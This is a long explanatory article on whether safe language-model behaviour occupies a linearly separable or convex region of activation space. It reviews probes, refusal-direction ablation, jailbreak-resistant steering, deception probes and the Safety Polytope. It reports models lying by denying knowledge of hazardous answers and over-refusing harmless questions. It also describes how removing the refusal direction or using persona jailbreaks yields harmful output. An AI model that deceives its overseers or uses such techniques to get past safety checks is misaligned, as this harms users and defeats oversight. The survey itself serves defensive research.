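# Is safe model behavior a convex or linearly separable region of activation space?

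## Activations, flat boundaries and convex regions

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the last of them back into text. Developers mostly make models safe by training them on examples of good and bad answers, or by having a second model check the conversation. Other methods work directly on the activations. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) call any method that reads or modifies a model's internal states representation engineering. Such a method can, for example, raise an alarm when the activations for a new request resemble those for known harmful requests, or shift the activations so that the model declines to answer.

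Many methods assume that one flat boundary divides safe activations from unsafe ones. Some researchers combine several flat boundaries to enclose a convex region (roughly, one without dents or holes). Others think that safety involves several directions and a curved boundary. Still others doubt that any fixed region is safe, since context may change what an activation means. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. Another part is about definitions, because the answer depends on which activations one looks at and what the word "safe" describes.

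### What an activation is

The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector. Each layer then adds to each vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) write this as a pair of sums in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The running total is the residual stream, and an activation h is its value at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, h has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 such vectors. Each vector is a point in the activation space of its layer, which has 4,096 axes.

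"The activation of a prompt" is defined only once you pick a layer and a token, and both choices matter a good deal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best layer was 12 for detecting deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), and 20 for recognizing high-stakes situations.

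The choice of token can even change which concept a method detects. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), building on earlier work by other groups, compared average activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, the difference between the two averages tracks whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, in the template text that closes the user's turn, the difference tracks whether the model will refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, these two difference directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers.

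A detector that gives one verdict per request also needs a rule for combining tokens, called pooling. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the vectors of all T tokens, z = (1/T) Σ hₜ, and classify the average. Other researchers read only the last token, or score every token and keep the highest score. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models. The probes flagged about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get past a model's safety training. Keeping the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous.

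No single pooling rule works best for every task. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the last token worked best for sycophancy, where sycophantic and candid replies differ mostly in their final words, while identifying high-stakes situations required the whole text.

### Hyperplanes, half-spaces and convex sets

A hyperplane is the set of points h with wᵀh + b = 0, where w is a nonzero vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, b is a number that fixes its position, and wᵀh is the sum of the products of matching entries of w and h. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, and in three it is an ordinary plane. The points with wᵀh + b ≤ 0 form a half-space, which consists of the hyperplane and everything on one side of it. Two sets of points are linearly separable if a single hyperplane can divide them without error. A linear probe computes wᵀh + b and compares it with a threshold, so its boundary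 is always a hyperplane.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In the notation of Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, whenever x₁ and x₂ belong to the set, so does θx₁ + (1 − θ)x₂ for every θ between 0 and 1. Half-spaces are convex, and so is every intersection of convex sets. The intersection of several half-spaces is a polytope, and each of its flat sides, the part of its boundary that lies on one of the bounding hyperplanes, is a facet. (Boyd and Vandenberghe say "polyhedron". The word polytope here also covers regions that run off to infinity on some side.)

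A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. A cone of activations is a region where the model's state may lie. Wollschläger and colleagues instead study cones of interventions, whose members are vectors that an experimenter adds to activations, or removes from them, to change whether the model refuses. These cones are convex by construction because they consist of all nonzero combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of fixed vectors b₁, …, bₙ with no negative λ. Their convexity does not imply anything about the shape of the region that safe activations occupy.

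Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls are disjoint. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, or equivalently the set of all weighted averages of its points. If a hyperplane separates the two sets, each set lies strictly on its own side. Each side is convex and so contains the whole hull of its set, which means the hulls cannot meet. To prove the converse, *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) takes the two closest points p and q, one from each hull, and places a hyperplane through their midpoint, perpendicular to the line joining them. If the hull containing p reached this hyperplane at some point r, a short step from p towards r would give a point of the same hull closer to q, so p and q would not be the closest pair.

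Linear separability can be tested without constructing convex hulls, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) reviews the practical tests, and linear programming is a common one. In one version, the solver looks for a w and b such that wᵀh + b ≤ −1 for every safe point and wᵀh + b ≥ 1 for every unsafe point. It either finds a separating hyperplane or proves that none exists.

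### Three shapes in the plane

If the safe points are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the unsafe points are (2,2), (3,2) and (2,3), their convex hulls are two triangles that do not touch. The closest points of the triangles are (0.5, 0.5) and (2,2), so the construction from the proof gives the line x + y = 2.5. With w = (1,1) and b = −2.5, the safe points score −2.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and the unsafe points score 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the line separates the two sets.

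Now let the safe points fill the square with corners at (±1, ±1), and let the unsafe points be (2,0), (−2,0), (0,2) and (0,−2). The convex hull of the unsafe points is a diamond that contains the entire square, so no line can separate the two sets. The safe region is still convex. It is the intersection of four half-spaces (x ≤ 1, −x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and −y ≤ 1), so a detector that flags any point violating at least one of these inequalities makes no mistakes.

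The last shape is the XOR pattern, named after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". A point is safe when x and y have the same sign and unsafe when the signs differ, so each class fills two opposite quarters of the plane. The points (3,1) and (−1,−3) are both safe, but their midpoint (1,−1) is unsafe. Likewise, (−1,3) and (3,−1) are both unsafe, but their midpoint (1,1) is safe. Neither class is convex, and no single line separates them.

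It matters here that the quarters are full. Textbook versions of XOR often use only four points, with (1,1) and (−1,−1) in one class and (1,−1) and (−1,1) in the other. No line separates these classes, but a thin diagonal strip, which is convex, contains the first pair and excludes the second. The six points in the previous paragraph are enough to rule out any convex region that contains one class and excludes the other. *Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes Needed* (2018) calls such sets "convexly inseparable", meaning that neither class can be kept whole while the other is split into pieces without some of the convex hulls overlapping.

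"The safe region is convex" is a weaker claim than "one flat boundary is enough", because the unsafe region may not be convex. In the second example, the safe square is convex but the area around it is not, since the safe point (0,0) lies halfway between the unsafe points (2,0) and (−2,0). If both regions are convex and together fill the space, the boundary between them has to be a hyperplane. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) notes the matching fact for samples, that two classes are linearly separable if and only if they can be placed in two disjoint convex sets.

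With real data, convexity and linear separability can only be tested on finite samples. A sample is compatible with a convex safe region if the convex hull of its safe points contains no unsafe point, which can happen just because the sample is small. Similarly, if a sample has fewer points than about twice the number of dimensions, Cover's theorem implies that a hyperplane can separate the safe points from the unsafe ones under almost any labeling.

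### Directions and features

The simplest way to get a boundary from data is the difference-in-means direction. For a layer ℓ and a token position t it is

v = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts).

The score of a new activation h is its projection vᵀh, and a threshold on that score defines a hyperplane. In the first example, the unsafe points average (7/3, 7/3) and the safe points average (1/3, 1/3), so the difference is v = (2,2). The safe points score 0, 2 and 2, and the unsafe points score 8, 10 and 10. In the second example, both averages are (0,0), so v is zero and every point scores 0, even though a square separates the two classes perfectly. v is also zero for the four-point version of XOR.

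Bajwa and Poesio point out that subtracting averages cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common. This is the reason for using matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. Without matched pairs, v may reflect the topic or style of the harmful prompts.

Such methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak form, which covers only some. The strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of the features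 it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, for each claim, the model, the location in the model, the feature, the dataset and the tolerated error.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is labeled. Linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello reached only 62% to 75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but 99% with "mine" and "yours". A poor result for a linear probe on "safe" and "unsafe" might likewise reflect the wrong pair of labels.

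A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that the network stores features as overlapping directions that are not at right angles, so an edit along one disturbs others. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to undo this overlap by expressing an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

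### What the word "safe" describes

A request, an answer or, more loosely, the model's state in between can be labeled unsafe, and these labels often differ. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technically worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. OpenAI's later training method scores the safety of the answer rather than the request's intent, because an ambiguous request can receive a harmless general answer or a dangerous detailed one.

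Datasets contain the same split between harmful prompts and harmful responses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts and responses, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Oldfield and colleagues also train on WildGuardMix, but they classify the prompts. A refused harmful request therefore counts as harmful for their detector but as unharmful for one that judges responses, so a boundary that fits one set of labels may not fit the other.

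The internal state is the hardest of the three to determine because annotators cannot label a vector by looking at it. Researchers infer it from projections onto directions obtained from labeled prompts or answers. Chua and colleagues did this for successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that cast the model as a persona without rules scored high on the harmfulness direction and low on the refusal direction. Prompts that rewrote the request in innocuous language scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal, and requests disguised as code scored low on both. Both the request and the answer were harmful in all three cases, but the activations at the end of the prompt lay in three different places. Labels on answers cannot reveal these differences. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) separates answers that openly acknowledge that a request is harmful from those that do not, but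 cautions that this does not show whether the model recognized the harm internally.

### Reading a boundary and editing with it

A probe classifies an activation by which side of the boundary it lies on. Steering changes activations while the model runs, in order to change its behavior. The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction r to the activation h, giving h + αr. Another edit, directional ablation, removes the part of h that lies along r, giving h − r̂r̂ᵀh, where r̂ is r scaled to unit length. A refusal direction is one that makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed.

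If the safe side of a hyperplane is wᵀh + b ≤ 0, the smallest edit that moves an unsafe activation h to the boundary subtracts ((wᵀh + b)/‖w‖²) w from h. In the first example, the unsafe point (2,2) scores 1.5 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the edit subtracts (0.75, 0.75) and lands on the line at (1.25, 1.25). The formula does not establish whether the model will then behave as if it had received a safe request.

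Bajwa and Poesio's results give some reason for caution. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) detected best on new kinds of data, while the difference-in-means direction steered best. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, perhaps because of how they built and pooled the data. Steering for high-stakes situations worked best at layers 6 to 10, well before the best layer for detection.

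Steering also affected some measures more than others. In the high-stakes test on unfamiliar conversations, the strongest edit moved the model's yes-or-no judgment of a transcript by more than the full gap between the two classes. The model's generated text hardly changed, with a judge model's average score rising from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. Lee and colleagues distinguish between features that can be decoded from a representation and features that the model uses to produce its output. A successful probe shows only that a feature can be decoded.

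### Measuring how well a boundary works

A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The harmful request has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

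AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Flagging requests also requires a threshold, and a stricter one misses fewer attacks but raises the false-block rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

A linear probe with an AUROC of exactly 1 separates the classes in its sample. If the AUROC is lower, the probe's direction does not separate them, but another direction might. Even when the AUROC is 0.5, the activations can still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. In the square example, both classes are symmetric about the origin, so every direction has an AUROC of 0.5.

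Thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. Guan and colleagues tested four probes, each with a different pooling rule, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All four had high AUROCs, from 0.965 to 0.982. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of the safe responses in a calibration set, but the probes flagged 10% to 19% of the safe responses in the test set. The probe with the highest AUROC flagged 19%. False-positive rates also depend on the kind of harmless text. Doda's last-token probes wrongly blocked 23% to 36% of the questions in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. And because most real requests are harmless, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the false-positive rate is low. Among 100,000 requests of which 1,000 are harmful, a detector that flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest raises 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

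Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain harmful output, so it depends on the model's refusals as well as on any detector. If a detector stops eight of ten attacks and the model refuses one of the remaining two, the rate is 10%, although the detector missed 20%. Guan and colleagues report that training on pairs of better and worse answers cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 41% to 3%, averaged over three models. The same training raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models refused from 21% to 28%, and the drop in attack success is hard to interpret without that figure. A failed attack is also not always a refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* includes answers that collapse into repetition in the total but counts them as neither refusal nor compliance, so a method that broke the model's ability to write would score well on attack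 success alone.

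## The view that one flat boundary separates safe from unsafe

On the simplest view, a single hyperplane in the right layer separates the activations that lead to safe behavior from those that lead to unsafe behavior. This would be convenient because a hyperplane in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,097 parameters, a few hundred labeled examples are enough to fit it, and checking a new activation takes one dot product.

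Steering experiments and probes both support the view, but they show different things. Steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even if no threshold along that direction separates safe activations from unsafe ones. A probe can separate them well by relying on information the model doesn't use when it answers.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-in-means direction at every layer and each template token after the instruction. They kept the direction that performed best in two causal tests.

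The first test, directional ablation, replaces each activation x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx at every layer and token. The edited activations have no component along r̂, so they all lie on one hyperplane through the origin. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the edit, they largely stopped refusing and produced unsafe answers.

The second test adds the full-length direction in one layer while the model reads a harmless request, which shifts the activation by the distance between the two class averages. The models then refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, which a probe's accuracy could not have shown.

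Removing the direction changed little else. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell more, from 61.8 to 59.5, perhaps because some of the questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse.

The direction also tracked behavior under attack, at least in one case. The researchers appended a string of text optimized to defeat refusal to 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B had refused. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. With a random string of the same length, the similarity stayed high.

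Some results fit the single-direction picture less well. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% of the time with its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. So in at least one model, something other than this direction can still prevent harmful answers. In later work, Wollschläger and colleagues describe cones of refusal directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. However, steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, which suggests that one direction may often be enough for steering.

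A bigger difficulty is that refusing is not the same as being safe. A model should refuse a request to build a weapon but answer a question about yoga. A threshold on the refusal direction could at best separate refusals from other answers, and whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the request. Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm", "danger", or something with no simple meaning.

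### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones

If a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, a hyperplane should still separate harmful from harmless requests after refusal is removed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this on 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model without safety training, a chat model, and a version of the chat model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on new prompts, including some from three datasets not used in the fitting.

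The average AUROC was 0.982, and the versions without refusal came within 0.003 of their chat counterparts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 79.7% of harmful ones. This is probably the best evidence that a single flat boundary separates harmful from harmless requests, although the direction does not separate them perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from all prompts before fitting. In the raw data, the harmful requests ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually did not, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by punctuation alone.

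The harmful-intent signal was also concentrated along one direction. When Llorente-Saguer removed that direction and searched for a replacement, the average AUROC in the four chat models fell to 0.598, and in the two Qwen models it was close to chance. But the direction depends on how one reads the activations. Pooling over the prompt's tokens gave one direction, and reading only the last token gave another, about 73° away in the same layer. Each direction still classified the other's data well, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

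The pooling also makes the geometry harder to interpret. It takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so two tokens with activations (3,0) and (0,3) become (3,3), an activation the model may never have produced. So even though the detector is linear, a half-space of pooled vectors is not a half-space of activations.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They tested four text-generating models with up to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which produce representations of text. For each layer, they computed the direction that best separates the average safe and unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each class. They then chose the layer where this direction worked best on validation data and trained a linear probe there. They trained each English probe on 500 examples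 and each probe for another language on 200, with half of each set unsafe.

The results varied a good deal with the subject. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most unsafe prompts and most of its alarms are correct. These are the scores of a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.978 |
| Prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) | 0.878 |
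| Social media, three categories | 0.800 to 0.834 |
| ToxiGen, a set of implicit hate speech | 0.749 |

If half the examples are unsafe, a detector that flags everything already gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.749 is a modest score. Ermellino and colleagues themselves suggest that subtle toxicity may need a nonlinear boundary or several directions. Their probes did beat existing safety classifiers on every test, but the comparison favors the probes because each was trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on, while the classifiers were used without further training.

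Ermellino and colleagues fit the "single direction" of their title separately for finance, for law, and for each of 16 languages. Good results in all of these settings show that many pairs of classes are close to linearly separable, but not that one hyperplane separates every pair.

The experiment that Ermellino and colleagues call causal validation also does not show that the model uses the direction. They took unsafe prompts that the probe had caught, subtracted αŵ from their activations, where ŵ is the probe's direction w scaled to unit length, and gave the result back to the same probe. Nearly all prompts flipped to "safe" once α reached about 4, while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. Both results would occur whatever w represents. Subtracting αŵ changes the probe's score from wᵀx + b to wᵀx + b − α‖w‖, which becomes negative for a large enough α, and a random direction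 in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so subtracting it barely changes the score. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, who let the edited model write an answer, Ermellino and colleagues never ran the model on the edited activations, so their test gives no information about its behavior.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide larger-scale support for flat boundaries in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They examined 11 models on texts about six scientific topics and found that the topics occupy low-dimensional, linearly separable parts of activation space. Separation was clearer in deeper layers, and it increased when the prompt asked for structured reasoning or aligned behavior, even though the surface content stayed the same. Most of this evidence concerns topics rather than safety. Their detector for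 malicious requests was a small neural network, whose boundary can curve. It substantially raised refusal rates, but we can't tell from this whether a hyperplane would have done as well.

### Linear probes for deception

Deception is a harder test because a lie and an honest answer may read the same. The label now applies to the answer rather than the request. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The usual training data, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), presents the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. Researchers then train a linear probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations.

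Such probes can work well on familiar kinds of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) trained them on Llama and Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) that argued for either correct or incorrect answers to factual questions. The probes' accuracy was at chance for the smallest models, 70% to 80% for those above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% for versions trained to reason step by step.

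Boxo and Yoo then repeatedly removed the direction that a probe had found and looked for another. They counted about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. This is compatible with linear separability. For example, if every coordinate is 0 for honest answers and 1 for deceptive ones, each coordinate alone gives a perfect flat boundary. But the finding means that a probe's hyperplane may be one of many, and that erasing its direction would leave most of the information in place.

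Linear probes perform much less well when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes linear probes for deception by AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers fed records of Gemini agents at work to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. A half-space in GLM's activation space also cannot describe the state of the Gemini agent that produced the falsehood.

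Al Zami and colleagues found larger problems on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. The benchmark's standard linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12 on this part, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's usual threshold.

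Even a good ranking on this dataset may reflect wording rather than dishonesty. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." They also built a new direction by writing identical denials after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

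That is decent evidence that some models represent what they know along a usable direction, but it is far from establishing a general boundary for honesty. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of six linear detectors caught at most 47% of the lies on any model.

### How the Assistant Axis is found

Researchers can also derive a direction from the characters a model plays, without any labels for harm. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that training turns a model that can imitate many characters into one that usually plays a helpful Assistant. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost, with five different prompts per role. Another model judged how fully each answer adopted the role. For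 each role with enough suitable answers, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers' tokens to get a role vector.

The role vectors varied mainly along a few directions. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variation they explain) accounted for 70% of the variance. On the first component, roles such as evaluator and reviewer lay at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay close to the evaluator end of this component, but near the middle on the others.

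Lu and colleagues compute the Assistant Axis at each layer as a difference in means, subtracting the average of the vectors for fully role-played characters from the average activation of the default Assistant. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first principal component exceeded 0.71. Part of the axis seems to predate safety training, because when the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant end, their self-descriptions mentioned more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant.

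To test the axis on harmful behavior, the researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. The steered model usually engaged with the question and redirected it towards something harmless rather than refusing.

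Models also left the Assistant's usual range without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed within it when helping with code and writing, but drifted out of it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

### Activation capping as projection onto a half-space

Constant steering pushes every activation, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore propose activation capping, which only changes activations that fall too far from the Assistant end:

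h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product of h and v, and τ is the threshold. Despite the name, this version sets a minimum for ⟨h, v⟩. If ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, the min term is zero and h is unchanged. Otherwise the formula adds (τ − ⟨h, v⟩)v. When v has length 1, the new projection is ⟨h, v⟩ + (τ − ⟨h, v⟩) = τ, so the activation lands on the hyperplane.

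Capping is also the projection onto the half-space ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ, meaning that it moves an activation to the nearest permitted point. The half-space has the form wᵀh + b ≤ 0 with w = −v and b = τ. With these values, the smallest edit that reaches the boundary adds (τ − ⟨h, v⟩)v, which is the same edit that capping makes.

If v = (1,0), τ = 2 and h = (0.5, 3), the dot product is 0.5 and the min term is −1.5, so capping gives (0.5, 3) + 1.5(1,0) = (2,3). The second coordinate does not change because the constraint doesn't depend on it. The table compares capping with the two edits that Arditi and colleagues used, for this point and for one already inside the half-space.

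| Edit along v = (1,0) | (0.5, 3) becomes | (4, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Adding 1.5v | (2, 3) | (5.5, 3) |
| Capping at τ = 2 | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |

The formula can miss the nearest permitted point if v does not have length 1. With v = (2, 0) and the same τ, the nearest permitted point to (0.5, 3) would be (1, 3), but the formula would move the activation to (2.5, 3).

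To choose τ, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers, from both the default Assistant and the roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. The average Assistant answer also lies at roughly the 25th percentile, so the hyperplane probably runs through the middle of normal Assistant behavior, and capping must change many harmless activations. This hyperplane is therefore hard to regard as the border between safe and unsafe states.

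Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings capped every token at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. One likely reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers can move an activation back across the boundary. The method therefore uses 8 flat boundaries in Qwen and 16 in Llama, each in its own layer's activation space.

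With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, a simulated user grew increasingly isolated and distressed, and the unmodified Llama model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The capped model identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

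This is the most practical success of the single-direction approach so far, but the 60% is a relative reduction. If success rates start between 65% and 89%, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still work. Lu and colleagues also picked the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds using the same kinds of tests they report, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new attacks.

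### What position on the axis does not determine

Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm. They generated 2,750 opening turns with different roles and questions, measured where each answer lay on the axis, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear prediction from position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

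Activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it led to harmful answers in some roles and harmless ones in others. This fits a weaker claim than linear separability, namely that one side of the boundary is mostly safe and the other is mixed. That may be good enough for a cautious developer, since capping keeps the model on the mostly safe side, though it also restricts harmless characters.

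The axis also may not fully capture the Assistant. Lu and colleagues think the assumption of a linear direction is probably flawed, and they tested no frontier models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the Assistant. The persona may also be less stable during coding than the 15-turn conversations suggested. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models and found substantial persona drift in some of them during long coding sessions. However, it judged the models' answers, so it does not show whether their activations moved along the axis.

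The roles "angel" and "demon" are the clearest counterexample to a single boundary. They lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. If they have the same position on the axis, no τ can admit one and exclude the other, so a boundary that separates them has to depend on at least one other direction.

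## The view that the safe region is a convex polytope

A second boundary could separate the angel from the demon, and further boundaries could deal with other kinds of harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) builds a safe region this way. In its method, the Safety Polytope, an internal state counts as safe only if it lies on the safe side of every learned hyperplane, of which there are typically 20 to 30.

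A natural argument for this shape is that a safe answer has to avoid every kind of harm, such as helping with violence or revealing private data. If each kind of harm occupies its own half-space of activations, the safe states are the ones outside all of those half-spaces. They form a convex polytope, while the unsafe states form a union of half-spaces, which usually isn't convex.

### The argument from average costs

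Chen and colleagues justify the polytope with the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which describes agents that pursue a reward while keeping costs below fixed limits. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is choosing the next token, and a policy is the model's rule for choosing tokens. Each kind of harm has its own cost and limit.

The convexity result comes from earlier work on learning safe driving from examples. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of a trip by a vector of features f and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, φⱼᵀf. For a policy π, f(π) is the expected sum of the feature vectors over all steps, with later steps given less weight. The policy is safe if φⱼᵀf(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every cost j, where ξⱼ is the limit on that cost.

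Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both safe, and that before each trip a driver picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. The average features of this mixed policy are λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂). Its cost is the same weighted average of the two policies' costs, which are both at most ξⱼ, so the mixed policy also stays within the limit. The set of safe feature averages is therefore convex. Any policy whose average features lie in the convex hull of the safe demonstrations' averages must also be safe, which lets Lindner and colleagues learn from safe demonstrations alone.

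The Safety Polytope applies the same kind of inequality to the features of a single activation. The mixing argument does not carry over, because the theorem does not establish whether the point halfway between two safe activations is safe. Suppose activations have only one coordinate h, and a state is safe when |h| ≥ 1. One model is always at h = −2 and another at h = 2. If you pick one at random for each request, every answer comes from a safe state, so the mixture is safe, as the theorem implies. The average activation is 0, which would be unsafe, but neither model is ever in that state.

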